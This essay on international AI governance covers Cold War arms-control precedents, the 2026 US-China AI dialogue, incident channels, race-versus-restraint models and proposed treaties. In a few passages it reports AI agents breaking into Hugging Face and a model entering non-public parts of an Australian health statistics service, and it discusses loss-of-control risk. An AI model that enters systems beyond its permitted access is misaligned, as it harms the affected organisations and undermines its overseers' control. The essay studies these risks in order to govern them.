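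The United States and the Soviet Union had different reasons for supporting the Nonproliferation Treaty. Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany, and the talks advanced only after the United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German crew members. American leaders feared that a small nuclear power could drag their country into a war. Both governments could also accept the treaty easily because nearly all its immediate limits applied to other states.

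The superpowers did not cap their own missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. By then each could destroy the other even after being attacked first, so a modest lead was worth less. In the RAND study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues treat this mutual vulnerability as a condition for the NPT as well.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A freeze would therefore suit the United States but frustrate China, as the Baruch Plan frustrated the Soviet Union.

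An agreement aimed at third parties would be closer to the NPT. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted a common understanding with China on risks from non-state actors and runaway agents, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Neither government wants terrorists to have help with biological weapons. But the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so keeping a dangerous ability from terrorists would burden Chinese developers more than American ones.

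### The Dubai conference of 2012

ITU members have cooperated fairly well on radio frequencies even when they were close to war, but they split badly over the internet. In December 2012 they met in Dubai to revise the general telecommunication rules of 1988. Russia, with support from China and several Arab states, circulated a proposal to give governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinated those names and addresses under a contract with the US government.

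The sponsors soon withdrew the proposal, and the remaining text looked mild. One new article dealt with network security and another with spam, and a non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to take part in internet policy. The text stated that it did not cover content, but American officials and their allies objected that filtering spam requires examining messages and that censors would cite the new articles as legal justification.

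ITU conferences normally decide by consensus. At this one, the chairman asked delegates to raise their nameplates to gauge support for the internet resolution, then treated it as adopted while denying that he had held a vote. The next evening, Iran forced a formal vote on a sentence about governments' right of access to international telecommunications, which passed by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions. The American delegation announced that it would not sign the treaty. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed on the last day, including Russia, China and Brazil. The 55 that did not included the United States, Japan, India and most of Europe.

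The Dubai treaty took effect in 2015 for the states that had accepted it, while the others kept to the 1988 version. Calls and data continued to pass between the two groups because most traffic by then moved under private contracts between network operators. States outside the telegraph union had faced slower and more expensive messages, but a state that refused the Dubai treaty lost almost nothing, so neither side had much reason to compromise. The United States ended its contract with ICANN in 2016, but it handed oversight to a mixed community of companies, engineers, governments and civil society groups rather than to the ITU.

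Governments split over who should have authority over the internet and whether states could use the rules to control speech, and technical difficulty had little to do with it. This fits Krasner's account of where cooperation fails.

AI safety tests could divide governments in the same way. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to reflect "core socialist values", while the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs American officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The two governments might agree on how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, but a test of whether its answers are acceptable would revive the argument from Dubai.

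### What the ITU decided about AI in 2026

The ITU's highest decision-making body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years. In November 2026 delegates from 179 member states met for three weeks in Doha and agreed by consensus on several priorities for AI. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists using AI securely and interoperably, supporting international standards, and helping developing countries build skills.

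None of these priorities limits which AI systems anyone may train. That probably explains much of the consensus, since a government can support interoperability and training courses without giving anything up.

At the ITU's elections in Doha, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). Four years earlier she had beaten a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. The United States and China will both sit on the ITU's Council until 2030, and Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) shows that an American and a Chinese candidate also won seats on the board that hears disputes over radio. Russia is not on the new Council. The United States and China can therefore still work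 together in a body with real duties, at least where those duties do not affect which of them leads in AI.

### What governments want from AI rules

The American position is the clearest and the most hostile to a treaty. The AI Action Plan describes a race that the United States must win, promotes exports of American chips and models to allies, and criticises the UN, the ITU and other bodies for proposing burdensome rules or letting Chinese companies shape standards. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, citing Fox News, reports that he has also said he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both want regulations. The two remarks are compatible if he meant rules that each country makes for itself.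 Despite his dislike of international oversight, in 2025 he proposed an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

China's official documents favour global rules, with conditions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports testing and human control but insists on national sovereignty. It also opposes exclusive groups and "technological barriers", which in practice means American export controls. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in September 2026 that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position suits China because developing countries have most of the votes in the UN and many share its complaints about access to technology. China has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its own laboratories, so its support for the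 UN does not show what rules it would accept for them.

The European Union has relatively few frontier developers but a large market. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company trained it, and lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. European governments would therefore like other countries to adopt similar rules, so that the burden does not fall only on their own companies. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a treaty modelled on it would not cover the uses over which the United States and China distrust each other most.

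Other middle powers are harder to group. The leaders who signed Finland's call want testing and an international institution, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want American chips for very large data centres and have little reason to support a cap on building them. Britain tests frontier models in a government institute, but at the Paris summit in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that China and India signed. British officials complained that the text was vague on global governance and neglected national security.

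Many developing countries worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy gives priority to skills, data, computing and investment. In the same year, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each government co-sponsored the other's text. Agreeing required little of either government because neither resolution was binding.

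These positions overlap on common tests, incident reports and technical help. They overlap much less on limits, because Washington thinks a binding cap would help China and Beijing thinks it would preserve an American lead.

### The UN panel and China's proposed organisation

The United States objected to the UN's scientific panel on AI, even though the panel's mandate covers only non-military AI and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

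The panel released a preliminary report at the Global Dialogue in July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) highlights the report's evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. At the meeting, Guterres announced a global fund for AI, a network to help countries build capacity, and pledges on child safety and environmental transparency.

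These are real problems, and the initiatives answer many governments' requests. But a report on human rights and democracy is unlikely to create a shared fear that would bring the United States and China together, since China's government rejects outside criticism on both subjects. Evidence about AI systems that escape control would be more likely to do so, because the two governments would not have to agree on how a country should be governed.

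China has also proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Premier Li Qiang announced at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and which would provisionally be based there. China says it would support the UN by coordinating development and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. It could attract governments that want affordable technology more than inspections. The United States would be very unlikely to join an organisation based in Shanghai, so the body might widen access to AI but could hardly settle limits between the two leading powers.

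### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have made little progress so far in talks with each other, but more than at the UN. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House expected the next exchange by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

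The United States and China use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed on this wording, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Trump administration generally uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, so the name does not restrict the talks to hypothetical systems far beyond human ability. Still, the disagreement over the name suggests that the two governments are far from agreeing on what counts as a reportable incident.

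On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in charge. He added that their interests "will not always coincide", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Six days later the US government announced restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

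Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi asked for closer coordination on safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the incident mechanism was still only an agreement in principle, with no clear scope.

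The leaders' meeting was separate from the working-level exchange they had promised in September. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the governments had confirmed that exchange for 27 November. It is unclear whether it happened, as neither government appears to have published an account by early December.

Bessent did announce one result from Shenzhen, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would go beyond the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement included the Shenzhen agreement, and Bessent's descriptions of it vary. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring both to "any military decisions" and to "major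 military actions". An autonomous drone that picks its own target would violate the broader version, but perhaps not the narrower one.

Holding the dialogue within the trade talks helps because Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly, but it also ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs and soybeans. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. China's foreign ministry has an arms control department that handles both AI and nuclear weapons, while the United States spreads responsibility for AI over several agencies. If the trade talks broke down, it is not obvious which American officials would continue the dialogue.

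### A hotline and a rulebook for warships

The political scientist Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks (2026), argues that the September agreement is a set of confidence-building measures and should not be judged as arms control. It does not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between them or provide for verification. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental war.

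Lonergan's main precedent is the hotline. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, a message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The following June the two governments agreed to connect their capitals with a direct teletype line. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from misreading its actions. In 1987 Washington and Moscow added permanent centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they gave those centres a role in cyber incidents. She also cites a less encouraging use of the hotline, on 31 October 2016, when President Obama warned Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election after most of the interference had already happened.

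The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement went further because it covered behaviour as well as communication. American and Soviet warships had been following each other so closely that some collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The navies also promised advance warning of dangerous exercises and met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common. Neither navy had to give up an advantage, because the agreement did not limit the number of ships.

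An AI version of the naval rules could forbid agents from entering certain foreign systems and require a way to identify and stop any that did. It would be harder to apply, because engineers who find an unknown agent in a hospital's network may need days to work out who sent it, whereas a captain could see which ship had cut across his bow.

Experts from both countries proposed rules of this kind shortly before the September summit. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance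 and healthcare. He proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same phrase for very different levels of autonomy. Bessent's varied wording suggests that they need such a definition. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### What an alert would have to contain

In September the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to have an incident channel but not on how it would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Without that requirement,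 Washington could promise to warn Beijing about a runaway agent but not know about one until it was in the news.

A bare assurance may also achieve little. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American agent in a power company's network and think there is a 20% chance that it is a deliberate attack. Washington would report a genuine accident promptly in 90% of cases, but in 80% of deliberate attacks it would also claim an accident. After receiving such a message, Beijing should put the chance of an attack at

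(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 18%,

which is hardly different from where it started. The table compares this with two other cases, using invented probabilities throughout.

| What Beijing receives | Likelihood after an accident | Likelihood after an attack | Beijing's new estimate of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that it was an accident | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | 33% |
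| A claim with a working method of stopping the agent | 90% | 10% | 3% |

An attacker would rarely hand over the means to defeat its own attack, so a denial that includes them is far more convincing than a denial alone. The incident channel should therefore carry technical help as well as statements, and engineers on both sides would need permission to share it. Companies and armed forces may resist because the technical details could reveal how their systems work.

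China has made tensions with the United States worse by cutting off communication. In August 2022, it cancelled regular military talks on safety at sea to protest against the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Chinese officials refused to take a call from the US defence secretary. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames both the politics of the moment and the Chinese hierarchy. She says nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. A channel for AI would have to work during such crises, perhaps by giving technical staff authority in advance to confirm basic facts.

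Lonergan acknowledges that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures. After invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing military information under a European agreement. She also warns that diplomats may come to value the process more than its results. These are good reasons to expect little from the channel, but it is still worth having because it would need few resources and would not require either government to trust the other's account of what its laboratories are doing.

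### Does AI need its own Hiroshima?

Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that AI had not had an event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. If they were right, rival states may lack the shared fear that makes them accept limits.

The history supports this argument less than it seems to. Hiroshima did not lead the superpowers to agree on anything important. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb that same month, the Baruch Plan failed the next year, and the arms race went on for another 16 years. The hotline and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had both seen events slip out of their control during the crisis. At its height, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission.

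A closer AI equivalent would therefore be a near miss that frightened both governments at once. The incidents of 2026 only partly meet that description. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face. In June another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, though OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Nobody died in these incidents, which involved an American company and mostly American or allied victims. A Chinese official could reasonably regard them as evidence of American carelessness.

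Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. If governments think better management would prevent such incidents, they will regulate companies at home and see less need for a treaty.

Lonergan mentions an episode closer to Cuba. By her account, Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because of a false intelligence report that AI had produced. Both countries were in danger, and neither could have removed that danger by winning the race. The episode may help explain why the leaders have made more progress on human control of weapons than on anything else. It gives less support to limits on training, because a fairly ordinary model can generate a convincing false report.

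Warnings from the industry also continue. Alexandr Wang, who is Meta's chief AI officer and co-authored the proposal to deter AI projects with sabotage, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humans staying in control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. His opinion is somewhat more credible because it goes against Meta's commercial interest. But an expert's prediction is still a poor substitute for something both presidents have experienced themselves.

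### Would both powers still rather race?

There is a strong case that rival national interests would limit agreement between the United States and China on AI. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's current five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Both governments spoke about safety in November, but neither offered to slow down. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks confidence in that lead makes Trump more willing to talk, but Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

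The opposing case is that an AI system outside anyone's control would not stay within the borders of the country that built it, and could do its first damage on the developer's own networks. China's leaders have a further reason for caution because, as Lonergan notes, they treat AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule as well as to national security. The Party works hard to control information, so it should not want a powerful AI system that it cannot control.

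In the restraint problem, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each rival, racing alone 4, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. Suppose each racing country also has a chance *q* of losing control of its AI, and that a loss of control by either country leaves both with −10 each. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 4(1 − *q*) − 10*q*. This is more than the 3 from mutual restraint only if *q* is below 1/14, or about 7%.

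If the rival is already racing, holding back is worth −10*q*, because the rival may cause the disaster anyway. If both race, they avoid disaster only if both stay in control, which has probability (1 − *q*)² if the two risks are independent. Racing is then worth (1 − *q*)² − 10[1 − (1 − *q*)²], which is better than holding back if *q* is below 1/11.

| Chance that a racing country loses control | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
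|---|---|---|
| Below 7.1% | Race | Race |
| 7.1% to 9.1% | Hold back | Race |
| Above 9.1% | Hold back | Hold back |

If the disaster left each country with −100 instead, both cut-offs would fall to about 1%, so a government would hold back because of a risk many people would call small.

Trust between the rivals decides the outcome only in the middle row, which covers a narrow range. Outside it, the outcome depends on how dangerous each government believes the technology is. If Washington thought the risk was 3% and Beijing thought it was 12%, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, even after a friendly summit. The model leaves out the possibility that one country is much more careful than the other. American officials who believe their own laboratories are much more careful may think that racing reduces the total risk, but Chinese officials can believe the same about theirs.

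Nobody has a reliable estimate of *q*, and each government has reason to distrust the other's estimate. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help. If American and Chinese laboratories ran the same tests for loss of control on their own models, each government would learn something about the risk from tests of systems it already knew, without relying on its rival's results or handing over any weights.

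## Proposed AI institutions that combine these mechanisms

Even if American and Chinese laboratories ran the same tests, neither government would have to act on the results. Several writers have designed institutions that would require action, mostly by combining parts of older ones. The designs range from a treaty that would ban nearly all frontier training to a body that would mainly judge countries' laws.

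### A ban on the path to superintelligence

The strictest design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It. It accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The drafters describe the text as an illustration and say many of its numbers are guesses.

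Members would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW: a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the 15-member council, but no veto.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the limits apply to earlier steps. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model above 10²³. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code in advance, and the agency could pause the run. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a closely related agreement, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The draft would therefore ban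 training runs as large as GPT-4's.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of top speed, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The limit would become less effective if the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months. In four years, the same cluster could then take about a month to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today.

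The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, more efficient chips and training spread across many sites. The agency could interview researchers and track where they live and work. No arms treaty described above goes that far, and universities would probably resist these measures more than companies would resist having their chips counted.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the related agreement for MIRI, which the United States and China would lead. MIRI names a precedent for almost every part of the agreement, and most of these precedents also fit the strict treaty.

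| Part of the treaty | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Promise not to build superintelligence or let others build it | Article I of the NPT |
| Chips in a limited number of declared sites, with exchanged inventories | START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range weapons |
| Monitoring of chip factories | IAEA safeguards and the monitors at Soviet missile plants |
| Inspections of suspected sites at short notice | Chemical Weapons Convention |
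| Limits on research | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment of discovery |
| Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | UN Charter |

A violator could lose its chips and face sanctions. If these failed, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. The council would review an attack only afterwards. Members could treat countries outside the treaty the same way, though those countries would have made no such promise. This would put the threat of sabotage proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* into a treaty, but attacking a nuclear-armed country would be just as dangerous as it would be without one.

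The draft handles withdrawal better than the NPT, which requires three months' notice and did not prevent North Korea from keeping its reactor and plutonium when it left. Under the draft, a departing member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving.

The treaty is less clear about how the restrictions would end. It would run indefinitely, and although the council could relax the thresholds, the text sets no condition for doing so. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) identifies this as an unsolved problem for such agreements generally. A government might accept a pause with an agreed way to end it, such as the ten-year hardwired pause, but reject a ban that other countries could keep in place forever.

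Washington and Beijing would also dislike the inspections, which a simple majority of the council could order up to 20 times a year in each country. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year in early 1963 to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

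MIRI's version is easier for the United States and China to accept because they would be the only initial members of its executive council, which would decide unanimously. But the unanimity rule would also let each country block a short-notice inspection on its own territory. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every large permitted training run on site, but this would not help them find secret runs.

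Other countries could not enforce either version against the two leaders. The strict treaty would deny AI chips to non-members, but most of those chips are American designs. But if both leaders joined, they could put heavy pressure on everyone else, much as the superpowers did with the NPT.

### A treaty that stops training when tests go badly

In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty that would let frontier training continue until auditors found the risk unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, says in its announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, that it first suggested the idea in *Time* in 2024.

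Developers above a compute threshold would undergo separate audits of the model, the security of its weights, and how the company makes decisions. These audits cover different dangers, since a model that passes every test may still do harm if someone steals it and removes its safeguards. An international network of government AI institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause.

*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that China must join the existing network. It proposes enforcing cooperation by controlling computing power, on terms that apply equally to China and the United States and replace today's American restrictions. A developer that refused an audit would presumably lose access to chips. The design combines audits like the IAEA's with the narrow supply chain that export controls rely on.

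The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose ten institutes test a model independently, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe one dangerous.

| Votes needed for a pause, out of ten | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| 3 | 99% | 7% |
| 6 | 63% | 0.01% |

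Requiring votes from three institutes to pause a company seems best, although institutes that use the same tests would make many of the same mistakes. This rule would also let three American allies stop a Chinese company, or three of China's partners stop an American one. If the two governments insisted that only a country's own institute could pause its companies, the treaty would amount to national regulation with shared tests.

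Joining would require little of the leaders at first, so they are more likely to sign this treaty than the strict one. The difficult decision would come later, when one country's model failed and its rival's did not. The US government already forced an American company to withdraw a model in June 2026, so it does not oppose stopping models in principle, but letting foreign officials give the order would be a much bigger step.

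### A bargain between the two leaders

In November 2026, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part case for agreement in *Just Security*. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that constraints can apply to how companies develop and deploy frontier models, in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

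Limits on the process stay effective longer than a cap on compute as training methods improve. The nearest precedents are the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow. If both sides are better off with restraint, the main consequence for a violator is that the other side stops restraining itself, as happened when those treaties collapsed.

But it is not clear that both governments would prefer restraint. As in the earlier example with a risk of losing control, a government that thinks the risk is small could understand the argument and still race.

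RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a more detailed model, in which two states compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its AI industry. Then, in every round until AGI arrives, it can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove it is keeping its promises, so restraint may fail even if both sides want it. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but only the risk of detection deters a state that would cheat to reach AGI first.

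In the model, punishment also becomes less effective as AGI approaches, because there is less time to punish anyone. RAND suggests linking what a state receives after AGI to how it behaved before. For instance, members might agree that a state that cheats forfeits its share of a joint benefit. This could work against a state that finished slightly ahead, but a state with an overwhelming lead could take what it wanted.

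Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Agreeing on the warning signs early would help, since neither side would know whose model would show them first. Enforceable brakes would be harder to arrange because each government controls its own.

The leader and the follower also have different reasons to refuse a deal. *Proving the Negative* points out that if a large lead would be decisive, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring that gives its rival warning. The article considers a weaker bargain, in which both countries declare large training runs in advance but may go ahead with them. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared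 to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. China could respond with its own threats over rare earths. A common ceiling that China could catch up to would be more attractive to Beijing, but Washington would have to give up its lead.

### Trager's body for judging national laws

Trager thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI development is unlikely for now. In December 2026 he proposed an international standards body that could be set up within months and would not send inspectors into companies. It would work in five steps.

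1. Governments create the body through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, so there is no treaty to ratify.

2. Members agree on safety standards. These could forbid the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.

3. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulators apply them to companies.

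4. The body judges whether each country's rules meet the standards, certifies those that do and flags those that do not. Laws are public, so it could find out whether the United States requires incident reports without visiting California. Data from cloud providers and leading developers would help it monitor what happens in practice.

5. Members refuse AI trade with countries that fail. They could reject AI services that depend on a badly regulated country and withhold chips, cloud computing and advanced models from it. The Netherlands could keep back lithography machines, Germany optical equipment, and South Korea memory chips.

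If a country has no law requiring developers to report serious incidents, the body flags that country, and the country's AI companies lose customers and suppliers in member countries. Those companies then have a reason to press their government for the law, even though it would regulate them.

Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

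The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a grey list while they work on them. The worst cases go on a black list, which in recent years has contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF cannot fine a bank, but its members make their banks take extra care with blacklisted countries. A bank that handles a risky customer badly may face huge fines or lose the partners it needs to process dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business in these countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that even being on the grey list reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

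This is strong evidence that a body without a treaty or inspectors can change national laws, but the evidence that those laws work is weaker. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to apply them. It had already begun to assess results as well as laws, and its assessors spend about two weeks in a country interviewing officials and private firms. An AI body would probably have to do the same, which would make it slower and more intrusive than a body that only reviewed laws.

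Trager also points to the UN's aviation and shipping agencies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise airlines, not the airlines themselves. Countries must generally accept each other's aircraft certificates if these meet ICAO's minimum standards, but may refuse those that don't. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model than nuclear weapons because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life.

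Aviation has a safety incentive that AI lacks, because an unsafe airliner endangers the airline's own customers and crew on every flight. The shipping system supplements paperwork with inspections, in which port officials board foreign ships and can detain unsafe ones. But a developer can use a dangerous AI model entirely on its own computers, so foreign officials need never get a chance to inspect it.

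The United States might well be the first country to fail the body's standards. Its national safety rules for frontier developers are largely voluntary pledges, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. A 2025 California law requires reports of serious incidents, so the body would have to decide whether state laws count. China already has binding AI rules, although many of them concern the content models may produce. The founders would have to choose between setting standards weak enough for the United States to pass and accepting a public finding that it had failed.

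### Would anyone exclude the United States or China?

Trager expects both countries to join, especially if their trading partners do. The FATF's record gives some reason for doubt. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on disclosure of who owns companies, but did not put the country on its grey list. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but did not blacklist Russia in the following years, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

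The FATF's power also depends heavily on the dollar, so its method works best against countries that need American banks. The body Trager proposes would have to use that method against the United States itself.

European data law is a closer test. The EU allows personal data to go freely only to countries whose laws it considers adequate. Its highest court struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020 because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. But European institutions were unwilling to stop the transfers. Most of the data kept moving under other legal terms while officials negotiated a third arrangement, which took effect in 2023.

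Governments have been bolder with individual products than with whole countries. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the second in five months. China grounded the plane the next day, the EU a day later, and the United States only on the third day. An AI body might therefore have more success certifying AI models than certifying countries. Members could refuse one American model after a serious incident and keep using the others.

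Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want smaller economies to use this kind of leverage together. In an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should open their markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. They hope for a common plan by the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

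The threat of losing access to member countries' markets is probably enough to make a developer accept audits, but not to make it halt frontier training. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 a year, of which 30 comes from member countries. If testing and audits cost 5, the developer complies. If a limit on training would cost it 50, it gives up those markets and loses only 30. If countries that provide 10 of the 30 keep their markets open anyway, it loses only 20 by refusing to comply.

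This is a problem for the more ambitious plan that eva b describes on the forum LessWrong, in which middle powers form a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence without assuming that the superpowers cooperate at first. The motive is understandable, since the alternative the plan describes is to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner of the race respects its allies' independence. But these countries would be demanding that companies abandon their most valuable work, and would themselves risk losing the best models.

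Chinese open-weight models would be even harder to exclude. The Indian Express notes that applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on them. A government can ban hospitals and banks from using the models, but it can't stop them at the border because they don't arrive as physical goods.

The table applies the four tests of a workable agreement to the designs.

| Design | Would Washington and Beijing join? | Can others check compliance? | Would cheating cost more than it gained? | Would the rules keep pace? |
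|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict treaty | Very unlikely without a disaster first | Large clusters fairly well, research poorly | Against most countries; force is not credible against the two leaders | Yes: the agency's head can change thresholds at once, and the council then has 30 days to confirm them |
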